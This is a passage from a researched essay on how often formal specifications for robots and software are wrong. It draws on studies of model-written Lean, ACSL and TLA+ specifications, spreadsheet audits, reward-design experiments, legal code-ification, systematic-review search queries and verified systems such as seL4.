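| All | 300 | 22 (7.3%) | 13 | 10 |

The specification was therefore wrong in about 4% of the problems (95% confidence interval roughly 2.5% to 7%). Oddly, easy problems had the highest error rate. The difference may be due to chance, or the reviewer may have caught more of the mistakes in problems that were easy to understand.

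The reviewer also missed some errors. A separate tally lists 14 specification errors, apparently because it includes one in a runnable postcondition. Attempts at proof exposed five of the 14, and the reviewer had noticed three of those five. If the reviewer caught the same 60% of all errors, the 12 found by review would imply about 20 in total, or 6.7% of the problems. Five errors are a thin basis for that estimate, and one of the two that the reviewer missed was very hard to see. It had the form ∀i, i < n → A ↔ B:

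- Meant: ∀i, (i < n → (A ↔ B))
- Lean's reading: ∀i, ((i < n → A) ↔ B)

As Lean interpreted it, the postcondition rejected every output. Proof also failed to catch nine of the 14 errors. In those cases, the team had already proved that the two versions of the postcondition agreed, but they agreed because both contained the same misunderstanding.

This low rate depends on a test oracle, which a robot's specification lacks. LeetCode problems come with reference solutions, which supplied the correct outputs for the pipeline's tests. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how models perform without an oracle. In that study, 15 models wrote preconditions and postconditions in Python for 2,347 LeetCode problems, with no chance to revise them after testing. The best model's specifications passed every test on 48.6% of the problems. On 500 issues from real software projects,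 the best result was 20.2%.

Models could often solve a problem whose specification they got wrong. One task was to replace every period in an internet address with "[.]". A model wrote a correct program, but the postcondition it wrote required the result to contain no periods, which rules out every correct answer.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether a faulty program misleads a model that is given both the program and its requirement. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with their thinking modes off, wrote a specification for each program in ACSL, a formal language for describing what C functions do. The prompts didn't mention that a program might be faulty.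 A verifier then tried to prove that each program met its specification, which ought to fail for a faulty program.

Each model produced a valid and faithful specification for only 24% to 26% of the faulty programs. That doesn't mean the rest were unfaithful. Of the 2,709 attempts, 979 weren't valid ACSL, and the researchers' software couldn't classify another 501. It sorted the remaining 1,229 by running up to 40 test cases on each:

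- 676 (55%) were faithful to the requirement.
- 368 (30%) were wrong, but the program still failed verification.
- 111 (9%) were "misled": they described what the faulty program did, so it passed.
- 74 (6%) were too weak to expose the fault, so the program passed.

These labels agreed only moderately with human judgments, so the shares are approximate. The misled and weak cases matter most, because in them the verifier approves a faulty program. They made up 11% of all valid specifications, and 29% of those for programs without branches or loops. The verifier seldom proved anything, right or wrong, about complicated programs.

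Letting the models revise their specifications in response to the verifier raised the share of faithful ones from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that further revisions can make a specification match the faulty program more closely. An engineer who shows a model the parcel robot's current controller takes the same risk. If the controller visits the desk first, the model may write a formula that allows the robot to do so.

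A specification can also pass a model checker because the system it describes does nothing. TLA+ is a language for specifying concurrent systems, in which the author describes the steps a system can take as well as the properties it should have. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models descriptions of 100 systems and ran a model checker on the specifications they wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Of its specifications, 87% parsed but only 16% passed the checker. The pass rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4% for GPT-5 and at most 1% for each of the three open models.

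In 64% of the failures by the three leading models, the names in the specification didn't match a configuration file that the models had never seen, a problem that had little to do with the specification's meaning. When the prompt supplied the names, Claude's success rate rose to 26%.

The 30 passes by the leading models are more worrying, because only 12 of them involved checking any real behavior. Nine were for systems that never leave their starting state, although every reference version does, so they passed in the same way that a robot that can't move satisfies G ¬*stairs*. The other nine involved checking only types, such as whether a counter is a number. The benchmark may be partly responsible for those, since its configuration files determine which properties are checked.

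The paper also gives a stricter figure, that only five of 300 outputs passed with a meaningful property, but this figure deserves little weight. Bisharat and colleagues replaced the properties with "true" and counted a pass as meaningful if the checker then reported a failure. No run can violate "true", so a specification that passed before should pass again unless it uses the replaced definition elsewhere.

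### Whether models make different mistakes

Models have read a great deal of formal text, so they might make fewer encoding slips than people do, and omissions and misreadings might make up a larger share of their errors. The Lean studies mostly support this. Most of the faulty human specifications in CLEVER misused the notation, whereas Sosso and colleagues found that the few errors in Claude's specifications were nearly all errors of meaning, mostly missing constraints. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained two smaller models to write specifications, and experts reviewed 100 outputs that had passed the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, all because they lacked a constraint on the input, such as a range of values. Among the 450 LTL formulas, the researchers counted 32 omissions of part of the requirement, but only six misused operators and two syntax errors.

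However, models do make encoding slips, at least in a notation that few people use. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had models complete specifications for 303 functions. VeriFast is a verifier for C programs that manage memory directly. The models kept the intended behavior in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. In a sample of the failures, 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of verifiers like VeriFast, including their syntax and their rules about memory.

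VeriFast rejects a specification with such a slip, and Lean's compiler rejects many slips, so they take time to fix but rarely remain. The checks probably explain part of the pattern, since they remove the errors that software can detect and leave the others. The ten missing constraints fit this explanation, because the automatic checks hardly tested the preconditions. Slips that parse can still get through, as the misplaced brackets around A ↔ B did.

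In temporal logic, the contrast between models and people is weaker, because people's mistakes are also mostly omissions. They may omit different things, though. People typically forget an "always", while models dropped a whole condition more often (32 cases) than a temporal operator (18 cases). *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) bases its error categories for single statements partly on 604,000 wrong translations by students. For passages with several statements, it adds categories for when a model invents, omits or contradicts a statement.

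### What remains of the spreadsheet analogy

Spreadsheet error rates measure how often people make mistakes when they write a cell. Those rates don't apply to formulas written by a language model, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of formulas. If a quarter of the drafts are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, a set of ten formulas has a 74% chance of containing at least one error after review, assuming errors are independent. To lower the error rate per formula to 4%, the reviewer would have to catch 84% of the wrong drafts.

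When most drafts are right, a reviewer can judge nearly all of them correctly and still miss many of the errors. In the review of the 300 LeetCode problems, the reviewer is known to have missed specification errors in two, or 0.7%. But proof independently exposed only five errors, including those two, so the reviewer missed 40% of the errors found that way. It would therefore be misleading to treat each decision to accept or reject a draft as a simple action with the usual 1% to 5% chance of error.

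Reviewers also have to catch omissions, the kind of error people notice least. The students in Allwood's study noticed none of the steps they had skipped. Similarly, when a model leaves a condition out of a specification, the reviewer has to remember the condition to notice that it is missing.

Whether reviewers catch errors may depend largely on what they read. A model can explain its formula in English, but the explanation can be wrong too. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, and ended up rewriting 29.3% of all the paraphrases in their benchmark. Their system therefore uses fixed rules to turn a formula back into English, and the user confirms that sentence. This removes one source of error, but English remains ambiguous. A manager who read F *shelf* ∧ F *desk* in English could still assume an order that the formula doesn't require.

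## Errors of intent: a correct formula for the wrong requirement

A reviewer who compares a formula with its requirement can find only differences between the two, so the comparison cannot reveal that the requirement is wrong. Laboratory error rates for spreadsheets include almost no errors of this kind, because of how researchers set up the experiments.

### What the experiments left out

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes the usual experiment, in which people build spreadsheets from word problems with known solutions, so that researchers can find every error. About a thousand people took part, and most of the problems needed only 25 to 50 cells. Across the experiments, 51% of the spreadsheets contained at least one error.

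The known solutions also meant that the requirement could not be wrong, because the experimenter had already decided what the spreadsheet should calculate. Participants could still misread a problem or skip part of it. "Omission" in these studies has the narrow meaning of leaving out something that the word problem mentions. At work, Panko writes, it means building an incomplete model because nobody considered all the factors, which people are generally bad at doing. Some of the lowest cell error rates, between 1.1% and 2.2%, come from a task designed to need almost no knowledge of the subject.

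Brown and Gould saw the difficulty in one of the earliest experiments, published in 1987. Nine IBM employees experienced with spreadsheets built three each. According to Kruck and Sheetz, in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*, 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors, and Brown and Gould thought this might understate the true rate because their problems were well defined and real ones often aren't. The participants themselves found the problems simpler than their usual work. Panko's table gives 63% for the same experiment. The figures correspond to 12 and 17 of the 27 spreadsheets, so the two accounts presumably counted errors differently. Brown and Gould's remark about real work was a judgment, and the experiment couldn't measure how much the error rates differ.

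### What auditors can see

Working spreadsheets are built for a real purpose, so audits of them could find intent errors, but the auditors mostly see only the spreadsheet and have to guess the purpose. Kruck and Sheetz describe a study of 19 company spreadsheets. One used several exchange rates for the Australian dollar in the same period, and another had a negative number of units in stock. Anyone can tell that these are wrong without knowing what the spreadsheet was for.

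They also describe a construction company whose controller added a row for $254,000 of overhead to a bid. The formula for the total didn't include the new row, so the company bid too low and lost money. An auditor could find this error, because the row is there and the total skips it. If the controller had never thought of the overhead, the bid would have been just as low, and nothing in the spreadsheet would have looked odd.

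The auditors who worked for Powell and colleagues couldn't ask the builders what they had wanted, so the 0.87% can include few omissions like that. Auditors are in a better position when they have an external standard. Two of the audits in Panko's list reported only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment. Tax law determines what such a spreadsheet should calculate, whatever the taxpayer had in mind, so a forgotten source of income would count as an error if the auditor knew of it. One audit found errors in 11% of 273 spreadsheets and the other in six of seven, but Panko gives no separate figure for omissions. A robot's objective rarely has a standard comparable to tax law.

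### One objective, four ways to get it wrong

Suppose parcels are piling up on the office shelf, and the manager adds a requirement: after a parcel arrives, the scanner at the desk must register a delivery. Her engineer writes

G (*arrives* → F *scanned*).

*Arrives* is true when someone puts a parcel on the shelf, and *scanned* is true when the scanner reads a parcel's label. The formula matches the requirement exactly. It also permits all of these runs:

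| Source of the error | What nobody stated | A run that satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten case | Several parcels may arrive before the robot sets out | Three parcels arrive, the robot delivers one, and its scan counts for all three |
| A proxy | The parcel has to stay at the desk | The robot holds the parcel under the scanner and drives off with it |
| An unstated convention | People in the office expect their parcels the same day | A parcel reaches the desk three weeks after it arrived |
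| A conflict between stakeholders | The receptionist wants the desk clear while visitors sign in | The robot unloads a parcel onto the visitors' book |

The manager would reject the first three runs as soon as she saw them and could then correct the requirement. The conflict with the receptionist is harder to settle, since the manager may care more about the parcels than the visitors' book. Software that checks formulas for contradictions can't detect this conflict, because nobody has written down the receptionist's rule.

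### Missing requirements in spacecraft software

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors found during the integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process that had made the human error likely.

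About half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioral faults, in which the software performed a function incorrectly. In other cases the software lacked a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or compared a value with the wrong limit. The main human cause of all these errors was a failure to recognize or understand the requirements. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause. Errors that didn't affect safety came more often from the design phase, so the laboratory method would have missed requirements errors, which were especially common among the safety-related ones.

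Lutz's figures are shares of known errors, so they can't be converted into errors per requirement. Engineers had presumably removed many simpler mistakes before system testing began, which would make requirements problems a larger share of the errors that remained.

Prokop's later NASA study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly, nearly all in aerospace. The reviewers judged that additional code could have prevented the problem in 40% of them, and only 16% were programming errors in the traditional sense. One incident involved F-22 fighters crossing the International Date Line on the aircraft's first deployment in 2007. Prokop asks whether anyone should have written a requirement about crossing the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better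 way to find the problem. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is closer to a proxy error. Its software wrongly detected the signature of a landing and shut down the engine too early.

Code can be missing because the requirement was missing or because a programmer overlooked it. Prokop adds that it is much easier to know what code to add after an accident. The reviewers therefore separately judged which problems nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort, and put 16% of the incidents (nine) in that group. Code was missing in 22 incidents, so even if those include all nine, people could have foreseen at least 13 of them.

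Lutz and Mikulski point out in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated embedded systems during and after deployment. An audit of the specification before deployment would miss these later requirements.

### Experts who knew the goal

For learning agents, the nearest measurement concerns reward functions, which serve the same purpose as a formula by assigning a number to each situation. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants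 knew that the goal was for the agent to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 for being hungry matches the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants tried something more elaborate. 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task for at least some positions of the food and water. With 30 people, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is roughly 36% to 70%.

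One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This looks sensible as a ranking of the four situations from worst to best, but a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over time. The agent gets 0.3 for every step it spends drinking, while if it walks to the food it may get thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and drink until time runs out. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

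The error was also easy to miss in testing. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behavior when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Someone who tested only adjacent corners would have approved 11 reward functions that fail with opposite corners.

These are proxy errors. Participants chose numbers that expressed the ranking of situations they had in mind, but the task required something other than a good ranking. The researchers had defined the goal precisely, so no participant had to work it out or settle a disagreement about it. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that defining the goal is often a hard problem itself, and that their method wouldn't work where nobody has done so. In that respect 53% is too low for real objectives, but in another it is too high for logical ones, because the manager's formula has no running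 total to misjudge.

The participants' way of working was typical. In a separate survey by the same team, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues report that *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) found the same method in every publication on self-driving cars it reviewed.

### Many versions of one law

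Legislators write laws that other people have to turn into software. When several people do this for the same law, the differences between their programs show how much the text leaves open to interpretation.

In a 2013 experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti, 52 programmers received the same speed readings from a car on an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits. Each wrote a program to issue tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on an Oxford blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. In temporal logic, two of the possible interpretations for a car that starts within the limit are:

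- G (*fast* ↔ *ticket*)
- ¬*ticket* ∧ G ((¬*fast* ∧ X *fast*) ↔ X *ticket*)

The first formula requires a ticket for every reading above the limit. The second requires a ticket only for the first reading in each stretch of speeding. If the sensor takes a reading every second and the car speeds continuously for three minutes, its driver gets 180 tickets under the first formula and one under the second.

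The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small violations, as the police usually do. The Princeton professor Alain Kornhauser says in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* that everyone treats an American limit of 55 miles per hour as 64. Strict enforcement would have penalized the driver in the experiment, whose car went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set correctly.

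According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. By that standard, nearly all the programs were wrong. But drivers have an interest in lenient enforcement, and people who live beside a busy road might have answered differently.

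Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave 15 teams a section of the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and most student loans. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Each team wrote a program that asks people about their debts and tells them whether the section applies.

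Courts agree that each debt has to be judged separately. Only two of the 15 programs did this correctly. The other 13 came from five of the six teams with a law student and eight of the nine without one. Several teams of computer scientists concluded that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. Some programs stopped asking questions once someone reported owing child support, so a person who also had a student loan never learned what would happen to it. None of the participants recognized the errors in their programs.

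### Whether intent errors can be counted

An encoding error is in a formula, so researchers can divide the number of wrong formulas by the total. A missing requirement has no formula, so counting it would add to the errors but not to the total. It makes more sense to count whole specifications, and to call one wrong if it permits a run that the people concerned would reject or forbids one that they want. But an imaginative person can find such a run for almost any specification. For example, G ¬*stairs* permits the robot to block the fire exit. A useful count therefore needs a fixed set of runs to show people, or at least a limit, like Prokop's, to what an author could reasonably have foreseen.

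Whether an error is one of intent or encoding also depends on which text is treated as the requirement. In the bankruptcy study, one law student drew a flowchart that ended as soon as someone reported a debt from fraud. A program that follows this flowchart contains an encoding error if the requirement is the statute, but it correctly implements the wrong requirement if the programmer was working from the flowchart. A team can avoid classifying errors this way by counting every misformalization, whatever its cause, but it then has to name a final authority on what is correct. For a statute, that is a court. For the parcel robot, it could be the manager, the receptionist or both, and the error rate would depend on the choice.

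Sometimes even the final authorities disagree. The bankruptcy section makes an exception for student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", and courts use two standards to decide whether it would. Under the stricter one, which most federal appeals courts follow, debtors must prove that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made an honest effort to repay. Courts in two circuits instead weigh all the relevant circumstances. A program that applies either standard everywhere is wrong in part of the country, but its programmers could fix this by making it choose the standard based on where the debtor lives.

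When no such fact settles the matter, both readings are defensible. It is probably best to report these cases separately, as Sosso and colleagues did with 13 tasks in CLEVER. Counting those as errors would have raised the share of wrong specifications from 50% to 58%. Authors can still be at fault for choosing a reading without telling anyone. Of the six teams with a law student, five used strict interpretations of the courts' standards because clear rules were easier to program. That choice would have harmed debtors without their knowing that anyone had made it.

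Without a proper rate for intent errors, their share of known errors allows a rough correction. If a share m of all errors are intent errors, and a study can't detect any of them, the true error rate is 1/(1 − m) times the measured one. In the Lean collection Formal Conjectures, 13% of corrected errors came from the source or its unstated conventions, which gives a factor of 1.15. If all the missing code in Prokop's incidents reflected missing requirements, m would be 40% and the factor 1.7. The estimate for a temporal formula that a second specialist has reviewed is 10% to 20%. The smaller factor raises it to 11% to 23%, and the larger one to 17% to 33%.

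The larger factor is probably too high for a newly written specification, because testing had already removed many encoding errors from the aerospace software before it failed. The smaller factor is probably too low, because mathematicians state their theorems far more carefully than office managers state their requests. Both calculations also treat a missing formula as a fault in an existing one, which is acceptable for a rough estimate but not for an audit.

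### What writing the formula reveals

Formalizing a requirement can also reduce intent errors. An engineer who writes G (*arrives* → F *scanned*) has to decide what *scanned* means, and may ask the manager whether a scan is what she wants. The programmers in the speeding experiment had to settle whether a single reading counts as an offense, a question that rarely comes up when a police officer writes the tickets. Lutz found that functional faults affecting safety were more than twice as likely to involve a vague or poorly organized specification, and recommended adding formal specifications to the English ones. The finding is a correlation, and Lutz didn't test whether formal specifications would have prevented the faults.

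More direct evidence comes from ISO 34502, a standard for automated cars that describes 24 highway situations such a car should be able to handle, such as another driver cutting in or braking. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote these descriptions as formulas in signal temporal logic. They ran the formulas for seven of the situations on drone recordings of German highways, using pairs of cars that had started at a safe distance and later come too close.

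The literal formulas missed a significant number of these dangerous encounters. One reason was that the standard defines deceleration by a difference in speed between the two cars, so a car in front that brakes hard but is still faster than the car behind it doesn't count as decelerating. Reimann and colleagues added braking itself to the definition and relaxed the conditions on where the cars had to be. The extended formulas detected over 96% of the encounters.

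The work also exposed mistakes in its own formulas. Early versions didn't require the cars to start at a safe distance, so most of the formulas were trivially true of certain recordings, such as those in which the cars were already too close at the start. An early definition of danger was so loose that it matched many encounters in which the other car hardly mattered. Formalizing the standard revealed gaps in it and introduced some new errors, and the recordings were essential for finding both. The standard is in English, and its definition of deceleration seems adequate until someone applies it to actual traffic.

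Without recordings, the benefit depends on what authors do with the questions that come up. The 52 programmers in the speeding experiment each had to decide alone what counts as an offense. According to the report on Robohub, such decisions call for someone with the authority to make rules. In the bankruptcy study, the two teams that produced a correct program both spent time discussing what the law meant. In one, a computer scientist doubted a partner's interpretation and looked the section up. In the other, the law student read court decisions aloud, learned how the code worked and wrote the final design as pseudocode. The other 13 teams also had to turn the statute into exact rules, but doing so didn't alert them to their mistakes.

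## Finding errors without a test oracle

Programmers find many errors by running a program and noticing that the result is wrong, which requires a test oracle. A formal specification can be the oracle for a program, but the specification itself has no formal oracle.

### The oracle problem

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a system's behavior. They compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. Write D(a) if the real oracle accepts a behavior a, and T(a) if the ground truth accepts it. The real oracle can then have two virtues:

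- It is sound if D(a) ⇒ T(a), so that it accepts only correct behavior.
- It is complete if T(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts all correct behavior.

A temporal formula used to check a robot's runs is an oracle in this sense. The engineer's F *shelf* ∧ F *desk* is unsound because it accepts Run B, in which the robot goes to the desk before the shelf. A formula that is too strict is incomplete because it rejects runs its author would have accepted.

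Nobody can check either property directly, since the ground truth is unknown in all but trivial cases. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012, and 317 of them take the oracle from a formal specification. But then the specification itself has to be checked. An engineer can write a more abstract specification and prove that the detailed one meets it, but there is no further specification to check the abstract one against. The last resort is a person, who may know about expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

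### Whether spreadsheets have an oracle

Many spreadsheets have no oracle either. Barr and colleagues quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker's description of "non-testable" programs as ones people write to find an answer they don't already know. A budget forecast in a spreadsheet fits this description well.

The 3.9% cell error rate comes from experiments that had an oracle, while the 0.87% rate comes from audits that had none. Some of the gap between the two rates may therefore consist of errors that the auditors could not confirm.

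Still, errors are easier to notice in a spreadsheet than in a temporal formula. A spreadsheet produces a number for one set of inputs, and the user can compare that number with last year's or work it out by hand. Sometimes the error becomes apparent later, as it did when the construction company lost money after leaving overhead out of its bid. A temporal formula is true or false for each possible run. The run that matters is the one the trained robot eventually takes, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

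### Search strategies, a closer parallel

Medical researchers write short logical texts without an oracle all the time. A systematic review tries to find all the research on a question, and its authors search databases such as MEDLINE with a query in Boolean logic. For a review of exercise after a stroke, the query might begin like this:

(stroke OR "cerebrovascular accident") AND (exercise OR training)

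Nobody has a list of all the relevant records to compare a query's results with. An unnecessary term after an OR brings in irrelevant records, which the reviewers see and discard. But if the query lacks a term, such as "physiotherapy", the reviewers never see the records they have missed. Similarly, a monitor that checks a formula that is too weak raises no alarm about the runs the formula wrongly permits.

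Sampson and McGowan (2006), in *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency*, looked for errors in MEDLINE searches from the 2002 Cochrane Library, a collection of health care reviews. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, checked the searches in 137 reviews published in January 2018 for ten types of error. Of these searches, 127 (92.7%) had at least one error, and 107 (78.1%) had an error that affected recall, the share of relevant records that a search retrieves. Here too, the most common errors were omissions, in this case missing terms.

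These rates are for whole strategies. If each strategy had 15 lines and errors were independent, the 92.7% rate would mean that 16% of lines had an error, and the 78.1% rate would mean that about 10% had an error affecting recall. Both per-line rates are within the 10% to 30% range for unchecked LTL formulas and far above the rate for spreadsheet cells. The comparison is loose because the 15 lines are an assumption and auditors can disagree about whether a query needed another term.

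It is hard to say how much the errors matter. *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* (2010) cites an estimate that MEDLINE searches miss 30% to 80% of published randomized trials on average. Faulty queries explain only part of this, since some of the trials aren't in MEDLINE. Reviewers also look for studies in ways that don't depend on the query, such as following citations and checking clinical trial registers, and these can expose gaps in it.

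### How well people judge specifications

When there is no test oracle for a robot's specification, a person usually reads it and decides whether it is right. Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well this works in a 2023 experiment. They had first examined 25 papers that described temporal logic as something people can interpret, and none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

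In the experiment, 62 people each judged 30 specifications in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag. Participants saw a map of the grid and a specification that limited what the blue team could do, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Half of the specifications were valid. Participants earned more for each correct answer.

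On average, the participants got 45% right. Answering at random would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned toward "valid", so they were right about most of the valid specifications and wrong about most of those that allowed the blue team to lose. Their 45% average implies that they classified fewer than 40% of the flawed specifications correctly. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

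Some participants saw a specification as a formula, others as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, and neither did the specification's length (17 to 49 symbols) or depth of nesting. Thirteen participants said they were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated with somewhat better scores (0.28), but these 13 were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. An expert's confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a specification is sound.

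A 2024 follow-up by Siu and colleagues, led by Isabelle Hurley, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants were given a simpler game, in which a robot had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of an opponent. This time the only answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw runs of the game before they answered. They had to draw three winning runs that satisfied a specification to call it valid, or one losing run that satisfied it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

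| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants who drew runs spent about twice as long on the task, but the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification. Some were off by a single step, while in others participants ignored whole parts of the specification.

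Participants who wrongly approved a flawed specification were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it, but three winning runs don't prove that no losing run exists. One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught.

The combined accuracy was 65%, and the bias toward "valid" didn't reappear as a significant effect. In both studies, participants had to predict the outcome of a game by combining the formula with a map and a set of rules. This is harder than comparing a formula with an English sentence, and many participants had never seen temporal logic before. The task was also easier than real work in one respect, because winning had an exact definition, unlike the office manager's wishes.

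### How many approved specifications are flawed

An accuracy figure doesn't directly give the share of approved specifications that are wrong. That share depends on three quantities:

- i, the share of specifications that are flawed before the check
- d, the detection rate, or the share of flawed specifications that the check rejects
- f, the false alarm rate, or the share of sound specifications that the check rejects

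Of all specifications, i(1 − d) are flawed and pass, while (1 − i)(1 − f) are sound and pass. The share of passing specifications that are flawed is therefore

i(1 − d) / [i(1 − d) + (1 − i)(1 − f)].

Suppose that 20% of 1,000 unchecked formulas are wrong, which is the middle of the estimated range, and that a reviewer rejects half of the wrong formulas and 10% of the right ones. Both rejection rates are guesses. The reviewer then passes 100 of the 200 wrong formulas and 720 of the 800 right ones, so 100 of the 820 approved formulas (12%) are wrong. If the rejected formulas are rewritten with the same error rate and reviewed in the same way, the share of approved formulas that are wrong stays at 12%. To get it down to 5%, the reviewer would have to reject 81% of the wrong formulas.

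If errors are independent, a specification of ten approved formulas still has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, down from 89% before the review.

Dividing the flawed share by the sound share shows what approval is worth. The odds that an approved specification is flawed are

i/(1 − i) × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

If d equals f, the second factor is 1 and approval provides no information. Participants in the 2023 study may have been close to this point. Their scores on the valid half and the flawed half add up to about 90%, so the share of flawed specifications they classified correctly was about ten percentage points below their false alarm rate. Their approval was informative only if they also rejected more than about another 10% of the flawed specifications for the wrong reason, which is quite possible.

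Suppose that people in the 2024 study were right 65% of the time about flawed and sound specifications alike. If 200 of 1,000 formulas were wrong, 12% of the formulas they approved would still be wrong, the same as for the reviewer in the example. But they would also have rejected 280 of the 800 correct formulas.

Without an oracle, d is hard to measure because nobody knows how many errors a check has missed. One solution is to plant known errors and count how many a reviewer finds, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Another is to compare two independent reviewers. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are two thirds of the total, there are about 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so about one remains.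 This estimate of the total is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as a missing "always".

### Specification faults that verification left in place

Checking a program against its specification can also reveal errors in the specification. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. Its developers wrote an abstract specification, a more detailed executable specification and the C code, and by 2009 they had proved that each level matched the one above it. Whenever a proof failed, they had to find out which level was wrong.

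| Text | Length | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | About 300 changes |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | About 200 changes |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 160 defects |

About half of the 500 changes to the specifications fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. If that proportion applies to both specifications, the developers fixed bugs in about 3.1% of the lines of the abstract specification and 0.8% of the lines of the executable one. A program had generated the executable specification from 5,700 lines of Haskell. The rate per line of Haskell is 1.8%, the same as for the C code.

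The usual error rate for code therefore seems to hold for these specifications. But they describe the kernel's operations one by one, in thousands of lines, so they have more in common with a program than with a few LTL formulas. The counts also include only errors that interfered with a proof, and a proof still succeeds if the specification and the code both lack something that users expect.

seL4's developers acknowledge on its website that users may have expectations that the proved properties don't capture. They have since proved that the specification implies several security properties, for instance that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. These proofs check the specification against formal definitions of security, but there is no higher-level formal statement to check those definitions against.

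In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for faults in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months, the team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the systems to networks and disks, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The team found none in the verified protocols, whereas users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

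IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server that carries out both copies could, for example, add 1 to a counter twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer discarded duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this gap in the specification and didn't consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the guarantee they had proved didn't cover duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

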